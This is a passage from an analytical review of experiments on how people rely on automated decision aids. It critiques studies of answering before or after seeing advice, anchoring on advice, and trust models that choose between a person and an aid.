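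The advice did influence the students. If a student is right on 52.5% of trials, the aid is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 37 trials in 100 and choose the same wrong number on about 7. They would therefore agree on about 44% of trials without any influence. In both groups, actual agreement was about 28 points higher. But aid-first students could have copied every suggestion without thinking, and they gave a different answer on more than a quarter of trials.

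Van Maanen suggests that two effects cancelled out. Human-first students had a low opinion of their own predictions, which should have made them follow the aid more, while the self-reliance heuristic made them follow it less. To separate these effects, he divided the students by whether they trusted the aid or themselves more. Among those who trusted the aid more, the order again made no difference. Among those who trusted themselves more, human-first students agreed with the aid 68% of the time and aid-first students 72%. He concludes that people favour their own first answer only when they trust themselves more than the aid.

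His account predicts this result, but the evidence for it is weak. If order had no effect, a gap of at least four points would still appear about 6% of the time (p = .056), which just misses the usual standard for significance. To show that order matters only for people who trust themselves more, he would also need to show that the gap is larger among them than among the rest, and the thesis doesn't report a test of this.

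The calculations also seem to treat each student's two blocks as if they came from different people. Degrees of freedom reflect how many independent observations a test uses. A comparison of 79 people has 77, but the thesis reports 155 for the overall comparison, about what 158 separate blocks would give. Two blocks by the same student are likely to be similar, so the second adds less information than a new student would. If each student's blocks were identical, the p-value for the four-point gap would rise from .056 to about .18. The correct p-value is probably between these two.

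The most serious problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the order changed the trust ratings themselves. Human-first students could compare their unaided predictions with the correct answers, and most saw that they were doing badly. Those who still rated themselves above the aid were presumably unusually good at the task or unusually confident. Aid-first students rated themselves much higher on average, so more ordinary students would have ended up among those who trusted themselves more than the aid. Random assignment made the students in the two orders comparable, but dividing them by a rating that the order had affected produced groups that were not.

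If the human-first students who trusted themselves were better than the aid, they were right to follow it less. If 75% of their first predictions were right, they would match the aid on about 56% of trials before seeing its advice, and would need to switch in only 27% of disagreements to agree with it on 68% of trials. People who simply follow the more reliable source would also switch less often if they were better than the aid.

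The ratings don't measure the same thing in the two groups. A human-first student rating her own reliability could draw on the predictions she made without help. An aid-first student answered only after seeing the advice, so her record included the aid's contribution. Suppose she copied the aid except when she spotted an obvious mistake, and was right on 75% of trials as a result. She could accurately rate herself above the aid while agreeing with it more than 90% of the time. Students like her would raise the agreement rate among self-trusting aid-first students, creating a gap in the direction van Maanen predicted even if nobody was especially attached to a first answer.

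A fairer test would measure trust before the order could affect it. For example, all the students could practise alone, watch the aid make predictions, and rate their trust in themselves and in the aid before the researchers assigned them to an order.

### Choices between conflicting answers

Only the human-first students have a switch rate. When they disagreed with the aid, they followed it 52% of the time and themselves 48%. These figures fit the rest of the data. If the students matched the aid on 44% of trials at first and switched on 52% of the others, their final agreement rate should be 73%, close to the 72.5% observed.

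The students had rated the aid's reliability at 63% and their own at 48.5%, so they considered the aid about 30% more reliable than themselves. Van Maanen argues that if relative trust alone had guided them, they would have followed the aid at least 30% more often than themselves, or in about 56.5% of disagreements. He attributes the shortfall to the students' better access to their own reasoning.

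But a person who wants to be right as often as possible, and has only these two ratings to go on, should follow the aid every time. Dividing their choices in proportion to the ratings would give them fewer correct answers, just as someone offered one bet with a 63% chance of winning and another with a 48.5% chance would win less often by alternating between them than by always taking the first. Not every student rated the aid higher, though. The average ratings and their spread suggest that students rated the aid higher about 70% of the time, so if they had always followed the source they rated higher, they would have followed the aid in roughly 70% of disagreements. By this standard, they under-relied on it far more than van Maanen's comparison suggests.

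The size of the shortfall doesn't show what caused it. People may need a larger difference in trust before they change sources, as in models with a threshold. They may also have felt sure of some predictions and unsure of others, which two overall ratings can't measure. A student who had just worked out that 3 always follows 2 could reasonably keep that prediction, even if she thought the aid was better on average.

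Van Maanen also tested which of the students' ratings predicted how often they kept their own answer when they disagreed with the aid. Relative understandability is how understandable a student rated their own decision making, minus how understandable they rated the aid's.

| Rating | Standardised effect on keeping one's own answer | Variation explained by this rating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relative trust | +0.32 | 9% |
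| Relative understandability | +0.28 | 7% |
| Feeling of responsibility | −0.29 | 8% |

Together the three ratings explained 38% of the variation between students. The last column adds up to only 24% because the ratings overlap, and some of what they explain can't be credited to any one of them. This analysis also seems to count each student twice, but its results are more robust, because all three effects would still be at or just within the usual limit for significance even if the second blocks added no information.

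The result counts against the idea that only relative trust matters, since two other ratings predicted choices about as well. It is weaker evidence for availability, because the students rated how understandable the reasoning was, not how easily it came to mind. The aid never showed its reasoning to anyone, so differences in these ratings came from the students and not from anything the researchers varied. The students also gave the ratings after making their choices, so someone who had kept most of their own answers might have decided that they must have understood what they were doing.

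Students who felt more responsible followed the aid more often, as van Maanen expected of people who answer before seeing its advice. But the aid was usually the better source, so students who cared more about the result may have tried harder to work out which source was better. The chapter doesn't test his opposite prediction for people who see the advice first, a test that could have distinguished between the two explanations.

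### Blaming the aid for its mistakes

The human-first students underestimated themselves by an average of 4 percentage points and the aid by 7. They underestimated themselves by 5 points in the first block, but this error was no longer statistically significant in the second. They underestimated the aid by 7 points in the first block and 8 in the second, even though the researchers had told them that it was right about 70% of the time and they had seen it perform at that rate over 200 trials.

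Van Maanen takes this as a sign that people give failures more weight than successes, and are slower to correct their view of the aid than their view of themselves. There is good evidence that they underestimated the aid, but the evidence that they underestimated it more than themselves is weak, because the difference is only 3 points and he doesn't test it directly.

These errors also had little to do with under-reliance. The aid was about 17.5 points more reliable than the students, and on average they rated it about 14.5 points more reliable, so it was the better source by either measure. The misjudgments could have changed a decision only for students who rated the two sources almost equally.

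To find out why people might judge the aid more harshly than themselves, the researchers asked what had caused each source's mistakes. They drew on Weiner's attribution theory, which concerns how people explain success and failure. A cause can lie inside or outside whoever made the mistake, and it can be temporary or permanent, controllable or not. People tend to forgive a mistake more readily if they blame it on bad luck rather than a lasting lack of ability. They also often find such excuses more easily for themselves than for others.

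The students rated each kind of cause from −3 (played no part) to 3 (definitely played a part).

| Cause of mistakes | Own mistakes | The aid's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Uncontrollable | −0.26 | −0.85 |
| External | −0.79 | −1.09 |

The students were more likely to blame temporary and uncontrollable causes for their own mistakes than for the aid's. The difference for external causes was not significant. These differences are small on a seven-point scale but in the direction van Maanen predicted, and he describes them as a bias.

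In this experiment, however, the students had good reason to judge the two sources differently. Someone learning a pattern can expect to make fewer mistakes as they learn, whereas the aid's error rate was fixed. Even a student who knew the pattern perfectly couldn't have predicted the 10 random changes in every 100 numbers. These didn't affect the aid, because the researchers generated its answers from the sequence after making the changes. Some of the students' errors were therefore bad luck in a way that the aid's were not. The students couldn't have known this, but it means their answers don't show that they judged the aid unfairly.

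The thesis also does not show that these explanations affected anyone's choices. It reports no test of whether students who were less forgiving of the aid also rated it lower or followed it less.

### The cost of keeping one's own answer

If the students had chosen between conflicting answers at random, their losses would be easy to calculate. With errors unrelated, 100 trials would divide as follows:

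| Who is right | Trials |
|---|---|
| Both | 37 |
| Only the aid | 33 |
| Only the student | 16 |
| Neither, with different answers | 7 |
| Neither, with the same answer | 7 |

A student who always follows the aid gets 70 trials right. If she instead keeps her own answer in 48% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, she loses 48% of the 33 trials that only the aid gets right and gains 48% of the 16 that only she gets right. That leaves her with about 62 right, a loss of roughly 8 percentage points.

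There is a shorter way to reach the same figure:

loss = share of disagreements in which the person keeps their own answer × (aid's reliability − person's reliability)

Here that is 0.48 × 17.5, or 8.4 points. This formula works even if the errors are related, as long as people are no more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one.

*Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment* (2007), by van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, analyses 86 sessions of the human-first task, in which the real loss was smaller. After seeing the advice, people were right on 66% of trials, about 4 points below the aid's accuracy.

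In *Aiding Human Reliance Decision Making Using Computational Models of Trust*, van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen (2007) report more detailed results from 43 students who each did the task twice. Exactly one source was right on 47.6% of trials, close to the 49% expected if errors are unrelated. On those trials, the aid was right 65.8% of the time, and the students chose the correct source 58.7% of the time. If they had followed the aid at random 52% of the time, they would have chosen correctly only about 51% of the time.

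The students therefore used some real knowledge when they decided which answers to keep, and this roughly halved their losses. Their confidence in a prediction was a better guide than chance, but they still kept their own answers too often. Always following the aid would have raised their accuracy by about 3.4 points.

The formula also shows that people who keep their own answer at a fixed rate lose more accuracy as aids improve. A person who is right 52.5% of the time and keeps 48% of their conflicting answers at random loses about 8 points with an aid that is right 70% of the time and 18 points with one that is right 90% of the time. To keep the loss from growing, they would have to follow the aid more often as it improves.

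People don't seem to increase their reliance on an aid enough when it has more to offer. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants, and compared each person's results with those of an ideal strategy for using the aid. People fell short of the ideal throughout, but the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped most.

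### A program that chose between the sources

Van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen also asked whether a computer could make these choices better than the students. Their program keeps a record of how often the person and the aid have been right. It starts by assuming that each is right one time in three, as someone guessing among three numbers would be. If every trial counts equally, its estimate for each source is:

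estimated reliability = (correct answers + 1) / (trials + 3)

When the person and the aid disagree, the program follows the one with the higher estimate. For example, if the person has been right on 6 of the first 10 trials and the aid on 5, the estimates are 54% and 46%, so the program follows the person. If the person has been right on 52 of 100 trials and the aid on 70, the estimates are 51% and 69%, so it follows the aid. The program can also give older trials less weight, so that its estimates adjust if a source gets better or worse.

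This is a simple version of the reliability view. Van Maanen and colleagues ran the program on the answers that students had already given. When exactly one source was right, the program chose it 66.4% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the students. Across all trials, the program was 70% accurate and the students were 66% accurate.

The comparison shows that the students didn't choose as a perfect record keeper would. They had to remember the results of up to 100 trials, without notes, while trying to work out a pattern. They may have wanted to follow the better source but remembered poorly which one it was. The self-reliance heuristic would also explain their lower score, so the program's success doesn't show which explanation is right.

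The result also gives little support for comparing records closely. Always following the aid would have been correct in 65.8% of the same cases, and the program's calculations improved on this simple rule by only about half a percentage point. The program did better than the students almost entirely because it followed the aid more often.

The researchers expected people to have information that the program lacked, such as whether they had lost concentration on a particular trial. So they added a step in which the program estimated how well it and the person had been choosing between sources, and deferred to the person when the person had the better record. The extended program did no better than the original, with an overall accuracy of 69%. A person's average record of choosing well doesn't show on which trials they know better.

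### Telling people whom to trust

These results came from simulations, so no student saw the program's choices. To help people as they worked, a program would also need to estimate whom they currently trusted, to detect when they were making a mistake. Van Maanen and others tried to estimate this trust with a new task. Eighteen people, working in pairs, watched simulated drone footage and decided whether ground troops should attack an area, help the people there or leave it alone. Each person saw their own answer, their partner's and a software agent's, and chose which to follow.

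A model that tracked each source's record separately predicted 72% of these choices. A model in which trust in one source also depended on how well its competitors had done predicted 80%. The researchers fitted the models to one session and tested them on another, so the second model's advantage probably isn't due only to its greater flexibility. This supports the idea that people compare sources with each other. But the researchers didn't report how accurate it would have been to guess that each person would keep following their usual favourite.

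They then used such models to guide people during the task. One version displayed an arrow when a person seemed to trust a source too much or too little. Another took over the choice when the estimated error was large. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.894 with the arrows, 0.870 with the takeovers and 0.872 with neither, and the differences were not significant. People were less satisfied with the version that took over. The guidance may not have improved scores because the program, unlike in the number task, was not significantly better than people at choosing whom to follow.

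Van Maanen reports that weaker participants benefited more from the help, but this may be a statistical illusion. He measured ability by participants' scores without help, and benefit by how much higher they scored with it. Unusually low scores tend to rise the next time, so people who scored badly without help would seem to benefit from it even if it did nothing. A separate test of ability, taken beforehand, would have avoided this.

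## Whether answering first makes people keep their own answer

In the 2010 number task, students agreed with the aid about equally often whether they answered before or after seeing its advice. Experiments with other tasks have given conflicting results.

Psychologists first studied such questions with human advisers. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, an experimental set-up in which one person gives advice and another, the judge, makes the decision. Usually, the judge answers before seeing the advice. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2005) applied the idea of anchoring to automated aids and argued that people who reach their own diagnosis first stay close to it and so rely on the aid less.

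Less reliance is not the same as better decisions, since people who reject more wrong advice may reject more correct advice too.

### How often people agree with the aid

Experts who answer first can be very reluctant to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the aid's answers with the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the aid's and could revise. The aid was right 94% of the time, judged against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

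Final answers matched the aid's 91% of the time in the aid-first group and 89% in the human-first group. This measure is not very informative, because the aid flagged only 11% of findings, and a radiologist who marked every finding absent would also have agreed with it 89% of the time. The groups differed more on the findings the aid flagged, which aid-first radiologists marked as present 71% of the time and human-first radiologists 65%. With so few participants, this difference is uncertain (p = .07).

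The aid flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 60%, so the researchers also estimated its influence by comparing findings just above and just below that threshold. These should look much alike on an X-ray. Aid-first radiologists marked 48% of those just above the threshold as present and 20% of those just below, a gap of 28 percentage points. Human-first radiologists marked 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. They changed very few answers after seeing the flags, so most of their gap probably reflects real differences between the X-rays. Subtracting that gap leaves roughly 13 points as the effect of showing the flag from the start.

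The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the aid's answer revised 70 of their 10,560 answers. They switched in about 5% of their disagreements with the aid. The students in the number task switched in 52%, and the people who predicted whether students would graduate in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues switched in 35%.

Order mattered mainly for findings that were not critical to the animal's health. When the aid flagged one of these, people marked it as present in 76% of answers if they saw the aid's answer first and 65% if they gave their own first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. This fits van Maanen's prediction that order matters less when people put more effort into a decision, though the researchers made the comparison only after seeing their other results. They had detected no effect of order in an earlier experiment with members of the public.

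### Accepting wrong advice

A larger experiment found that answering first protects people from bad advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to answer first, see the advice first or work without an aid. The main comparison covers 148 people in the two aided groups. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

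The advice was correct in six scenarios and contained a plausible mistake in the other six. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random.

| Advice | Outcome | Human-first | Aid-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Correct answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
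| Misleading | Copied both the wrong plan and the wrong reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading | Other mistake | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Correct | Correct answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

With misleading advice, human-first trainees did about as well as trainees with no aid, while aid-first trainees did worse. Extra time doesn't explain the benefit of answering first, because the aid-first group spent somewhat longer on the scenarios. Yan had also prompted that group to reread each scenario and reconsider.

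*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) also reports a reduction in over-reliance, but its experiment doesn't show that answering first was the reason. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. An aid identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time and suggested replacements, with an explanation. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on their group. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they interrupt quick decisions and encourage people to think.

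When the aid was wrong, people shown its suggestion from the start removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. Spillner and Fogliato both cite this study as evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance. But the 48% combines all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so waiting for the advice may have worked as well as answering before it.

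Spillner and colleagues found the opposite effect with an aid that was right 73% of the time. The 146 people who answered first had about 58% higher odds of accepting wrong advice (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) than the 152 who saw the advice first.

To roughly estimate the size of this effect, suppose people's first answers were as accurate on these questions as on the rest, and they switched at their usual rate. About 33% would have started with the same wrong answer as the aid, and another 23% would have switched to it, for a total of 56%. The total for the aid-first group would be about 45%.

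This result depends on only four students' records, because everyone saw the same 15 records and the aid was wrong about the same four. The statistical model accounts for differences in difficulty between records, but apparently not for differences in how much order matters. With four different records, the effect might have been smaller or absent.

### Getting more answers right

Whether answering first improves accuracy depends on how often the aid is wrong. If q is the aid's reliability:

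change in accuracy = (1 − q) × gain when the advice is wrong − q × loss when it is correct

In the meal experiment, people in the forcing designs identified the right ingredient 27% of the time when the aid was wrong, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. Across all questions, though, the forcing groups scored 57% and the others 56%. The aid was right on 75% of questions, so forcing appears to have lowered accuracy on those from about 72% to 67%. That loss nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the other quarter. On the questions where the aid was wrong, people without an aid were right 49% of the time, so forcing undid only part of the harm from wrong suggestions.

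Answering first raised the accuracy of Yan's trainees by 16 points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by 1 point when the advice was correct. Half of the advice was misleading, so accuracy rose by nearly 8 points overall. If the same gain and loss applied with other aids, answering first would improve accuracy with any aid that is right less than about 94% of the time. But the estimate is uncertain, and the loss could plausibly be as large as 12 points, which would lower that limit to about 57%. Yan's result therefore doesn't establish that answering first would help with an aid that is usually right.

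By the formula, the veterinary radiologists should do better if they see the advice first. On findings that radiologists generally agree about, those who answered first were 4 points more accurate when the aid was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right. The aid was rarely wrong, so the loss outweighs the gain. Overall, radiologists who answered first scored 90% and those who saw the advice first scored 91%, which was not a significant difference. Marking every finding absent would have scored 93%.

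Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found that answering first improved predictions of risk. They asked 1,156 people how likely defendants were to be arrested or miss court before their trial, and 732 people how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person judged 40 cases, choosing a risk between 0% and 100% in steps of 10. Green and Chen scored each prediction as follows:

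score = 1 − (predicted risk − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the aid | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Aid-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first, before the advice | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Human-first, after the advice | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Aid alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Human-first participants ended with better scores than aid-first participants in both tasks. Their first answers, given before they saw the aid's advice on a case, already showed most of their improvement over people without the aid. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the aid's predictions on earlier cases had trained them. To see whether such a benefit lasts, Yan tested the trainee teachers without an aid two weeks later. Those who had answered first scored 47% and those who had seen the advice first scored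 41%, but the difference was not significant.

The differences between the two orders in Green and Chen's experiment are small, and their tests seem to treat each person's 40 predictions as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Still, the same pattern appeared in two tasks, which is some reason to believe the effect is real. Answering first also reduced a racial bias. Compared with the aid's predictions, participants who saw the aid's prediction first rated Black defendants 2.3 points riskier relative to white ones, while those who answered first rated them 0.6 points riskier.

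The next table compares participants who answered before seeing the aid's advice with those who saw the advice first. For Buçinca and colleagues, it compares all three forcing designs with the designs that showed advice immediately.

| Experiment | Participants | Aid's reliability | Agreement with the aid | Acceptance of wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | 1,156 and 732 members of the public | Gave risks, not fixed answers | Not reported for this comparison | Not reported | Higher |
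| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 members of the public | 75% | Not reported | Lower | No significant difference |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | 94% | Lower | Lower | No significant difference |
| Yan | 148 trainee teachers | 50% | Lower for misleading advice only | Lower | Higher, because half the advice was misleading |
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 members of the public | 73% | Slightly higher (p = .06) | Higher | Not reported by order |

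### What could explain the conflicting results

The experiments by Yan and by Spillner and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile. Both measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and participants in both got no feedback during the task on whether their answers were correct. Differences in feedback or measure therefore can't explain why answering first helped in one experiment and hurt in the other.

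Relative trust could explain the difference between the studies. Yan's trainees abandoned a correct first answer in 10.3% of cases with misleading advice, and corrected a wrong one in 19.5% of cases with correct advice. Their final scores imply that their first answers were right between 46% and 64% of the time, while the aid was right 50% of the time. Spillner's participants were less accurate than the aid before they saw its advice, so the trainees may have had more reason to trust themselves. But neither study measured relative trust before people made their choices, so nobody knows whether the trainees did trust themselves more.

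People are more likely to keep an answer they feel sure about. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 disagreements between an aid and 27 people who had answered first. Each additional point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of adopting the aid's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether each answer was correct. This supports the trust account, but it also fits the availability account, because people may feel surer of an answer that came to mind easily.

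Answering first may also have changed how much people trusted themselves, which is how the trust account would explain an effect of order. In Spillner's experiment, working alone may have shown people how hard the task was. The students in the number task rated themselves lower when they answered first, although they had feedback and Spillner's participants didn't. Yan's trainees were, on average, about equally confident in their final answers in both orders when correct and incorrect answers were considered separately. That gives no sign of a change in self-trust, but Yan recorded their confidence after they had seen the advice.

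In Spillner's study, participants' trust ratings explain little of their behaviour. Among those who answered first, reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in switch rates. People who felt they knew little about the subject trusted the aid less, yet relied on it just as much. Half of the participants saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best supported the aid's prediction. With explanations, people who answered first reported more trust in the aid than people who saw its advice first (3.34 versus 3.09 on a five-point scale). Without explanations, the ratings were about equal (3.20 and 3.25). But explanations did not significantly affect how often people accepted wrong advice.

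Expertise might explain why the radiologists were so reluctant to change their answers. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found in *Do as AI say* that physicians with less expertise in a task were more likely to agree with diagnostic advice. But none of the experiments here compared experts and novices on the same task both when they answered first and when they saw the advice first. The closest comparison is between Yan's undergraduate and master's students, who benefited about equally from answering first.

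The radiologists may also have been unwilling to repeat work. Each had just assessed 33 findings and would have had to revisit them, whereas Spillner's participants had a single yes-or-no answer to reconsider. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes mental effort. Radiologists who answered first found the aid useful on only 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% for the others. Spillner's participants had also spent time on their first answers, but they became more open to advice. An experiment could test this explanation by keeping the first task the same and varying how much work it takes to revise the answer.

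How much people enjoy mental effort may matter too. In the meal experiment, when the aid was wrong, forcing raised the score for choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

Feedback changes how much people rely on an aid, but it is unknown whether it changes the effect of answering first. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, expected feedback to make people rely more on an aid that outperforms them, by increasing their trust in it or reducing their confidence in themselves. Green and Chen found the reverse when they told some people who saw the aid's prediction before answering the outcome of every case. When making predictions about defendants, these people matched the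 aid 43% of the time on the first case and 26% afterwards. Many responded to the yes-or-no outcomes by predicting 0% or 100%, which lowered their scores. Green and Chen didn't test feedback with people who answered before seeing the aid's prediction.

### How to tell availability from trust

People who copy an aid without thinking should be as likely to copy its incorrect advice as its correct advice. If answering first only prevents this copying, it should reduce agreement with both. The reduction should be smaller for correct advice, because people's own answers often match it anyway.

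Yan's results allow a rough check, assuming that trainees' unaided answers would match correct advice 55% of the time and misleading advice 15% of the time. The observed copying rates for misleading advice then imply that, when their own answer would have differed, trainees adopted the aid's answer about 13% of the time if they answered first and 37% if they saw the advice first. At the same rates, they would have agreed with correct advice 61% and 72% of the time, a gap of 11 points, but the actual gap was 1 point. This suggests that answering first helped trainees recognise good advice as well as making them less likely to copy, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of 11 points.

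The trainees also changed their answers in ways the advice didn't recommend. The balanced design should have made their first answers equally good in both sets of scenarios. If it did, the rate at which they switched to a correct answer after misleading advice and the rate at which they abandoned a correct answer after correct advice must add up to about 18 percentage points. Some trainees apparently treated disagreement with the advice as a reason to think again. Both accounts leave out this possibility because they describe only a choice between two existing answers.

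A decisive experiment would measure people's trust in the aid before assigning them to answer either before or after seeing its advice. It would also include enough correct and incorrect advice to analyse each separately, and have another group answer without an aid. The table shows what each possible result would support.

| Effect of answering first, at equal relative trust | What it would support |
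|---|---|
| No change in agreement | The trust account |
| Less agreement with correct and incorrect advice, but only among people who trust themselves more than the aid | Van Maanen's availability account |
| Less agreement with incorrect advice only | Thinking first helps people judge the advice, which neither account predicts |
| More agreement, as Spillner and colleagues found | Neither account |

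The pattern Van Maanen predicted could still occur because people commit to an answer once they record it, rather than because the answer comes to mind easily. A study could separate these causes with a wait like the 30-second one Buçinca and colleagues used. Before seeing the advice, one group would think about each case without recording an answer, while another would record one. If both groups then resisted the advice equally, having an opinion would be enough to explain the effect. If only the group that recorded an answer resisted, commitment would be the better explanation.

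## How far advice seen first pulls a judgment

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the aid's answer, and how far they move shows how strongly the advice influenced them.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an aid's estimate on the screen, along with marks on the cells it had detected. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit. The aid was a working program that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

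In the second round, the experts saw the aid's advice before making their own estimates. Unlike most experiments that use this order, this one also includes each expert's own earlier estimates, which the experts had probably forgotten after two weeks.

With the aid, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was. The mean weight of advice was 0.51, which suggests that the experts moved about halfway towards the aid. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that ignores the direction of movement:

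weight = distance moved / (distance moved + remaining distance to the advice)

This keeps every value between 0 and 1, but it can make people look influenced when they weren't. Suppose an expert estimates 40% alone and 50% two weeks later, when the aid shows 30%. She has moved away from the advice, but her weight on the advice is 10 / (10 + 20), or 0.33.

The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how much the final answers depended on the experts' earlier estimates and on the aid's figures.

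| Aided estimates | Weight of the expert's earlier estimate | Weight of the aid's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten seconds | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Aid closer to the truth than the earlier estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Aid further from the truth than the earlier estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Neither method isolates the aid's influence, because nobody repeated the task without the aid. Suppose one image contains 70% tumour cells and another 20%. An expert taking a second look will give the first image a higher estimate, and so will the aid, which makes the aid seem influential even if she ignores it. If the aid were as accurate as she is, and her errors in the two rounds were unrelated, the model would give her earlier estimate and the aid's figure equal weight even if the aid had no influence on her. Her errors in the two rounds were probably related, and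 the fall in average error suggests that the aid had a real effect, but 0.44 may overstate it.

More experienced experts gave the aid's advice less weight, by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience. People with more than 15 years in the field therefore gave it about 0.18 less weight than those with under five, though only two people had under five years. The weight also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, but this result was of borderline significance. Both findings fit the view that people compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves.

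Confidence in the aided estimate had the opposite relationship, and each extra point went with a 0.08 increase in the weight. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people rely on the aid more when it reassures them. But the experts rated their confidence after answering, so they may instead have felt surer because their answers were close to the aid's.

### Whether a weight near one half is a bias

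Collins points out in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that many anchors are sensible starting points. An aid's estimate is one of them, so moving towards it is a mistake only if people give it more weight than it deserves.

The aid was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so neither was clearly better. If their errors were also unrelated, the best weight to give the aid was about 0.5. An average weight near 0.5 is therefore no evidence of bias here. It is closer to the best weight than the 0.3 or so that people typically give advice from others.

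Even when the average is good, people may move too far towards poor advice and not far enough towards good advice. The experts gave the aid a weight of 0.74 when its figure was better than their own and 0.30 when it was worse, so they apparently had some sense of when to trust it. The difference probably overstates how well they judged the aid, because an unusually bad first estimate tends to improve on a second look, which brings it closer to a more accurate aid's figure even if the expert ignores the advice.

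The weight of 0.30 means that people also moved towards poor advice. One genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, and Rosbach and colleagues found that experts crossed this threshold to agree with the aid in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. The aid brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but these changes did slightly more harm than good to decisions based on the threshold. Some experts might have crossed it on a second look anyway.

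### A random number from a supposed colleague

Experts can also anchor on information they think comes from a person. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, showed radiologists a percentage before each mammogram and told them it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer. A computer had actually picked the number at random. The radiologists gave an initial estimate before seeing the scan and a final one after.

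In the first experiment, 12 radiologists gave initial estimates that closely followed the random numbers (a correlation of 0.68), which was reasonable because they had no other information. But their final estimates were no higher for scans with cancer than for scans without it.

The second experiment tested whether the scans were simply too hard. Fifteen other radiologists judged some scans with a number and some without. Branch and colleagues measured how often a scan with cancer got a higher rating than a scan without cancer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologists scored 0.71 without the number and 0.48 with it.

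The drop is too large to be explained by the radiologists sensibly giving a colleague's opinion some weight. If they had averaged their own estimates with the random numbers, and both varied by similar amounts, their score should have fallen only to about 0.65. They seem to have given the scan much less weight than they would have without the advice.

Stating an estimate before seeing the scan may have strengthened the effect, because it led the radiologists to adopt the supposed colleague's opinion as their own. But they also had to make an initial guess when they were given no number, and they could still detect cancer then.

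Each radiologist judged only 12 scans, too few to discover that the numbers were useless. Branch and colleagues describe the result as proof that anchoring can override what an expert sees, not as an estimate of how often it does. They suggest that doctors who give a second opinion shouldn't see the first one beforehand.

### Advice that informs and advice that triggers a response

The mammography results don't show whether the radiologists weighed the number against the scan or hardly used the scan. Loft and four colleagues addressed this question in air-traffic experiments, using a model of how a decision develops. The task has only two answers, but the model can measure a pull too weak to change the answer.

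Participants watched two aircraft approach a crossing point and decided whether the aircraft would come too close to each other. In the model of this task, as in the model of the X-ray experiments, evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches its threshold. Advice can make evidence build up faster for the answer it recommends, or more slowly for the other.

Suppose both thresholds are 10 units. The aircraft are safe, and what the person sees adds 4 units a second to "no conflict" and 1 unit a second to "conflict". Without advice, the person correctly answers "no conflict" after 2.5 seconds. Now the aid wrongly reports a conflict:

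- If the advice slows the evidence for "no conflict" to 2 units a second, the person still answers correctly, but after 5 seconds.
- If it instead adds 5 units a second to "conflict", that answer reaches its threshold after 1.7 seconds, and the person gets it wrong.

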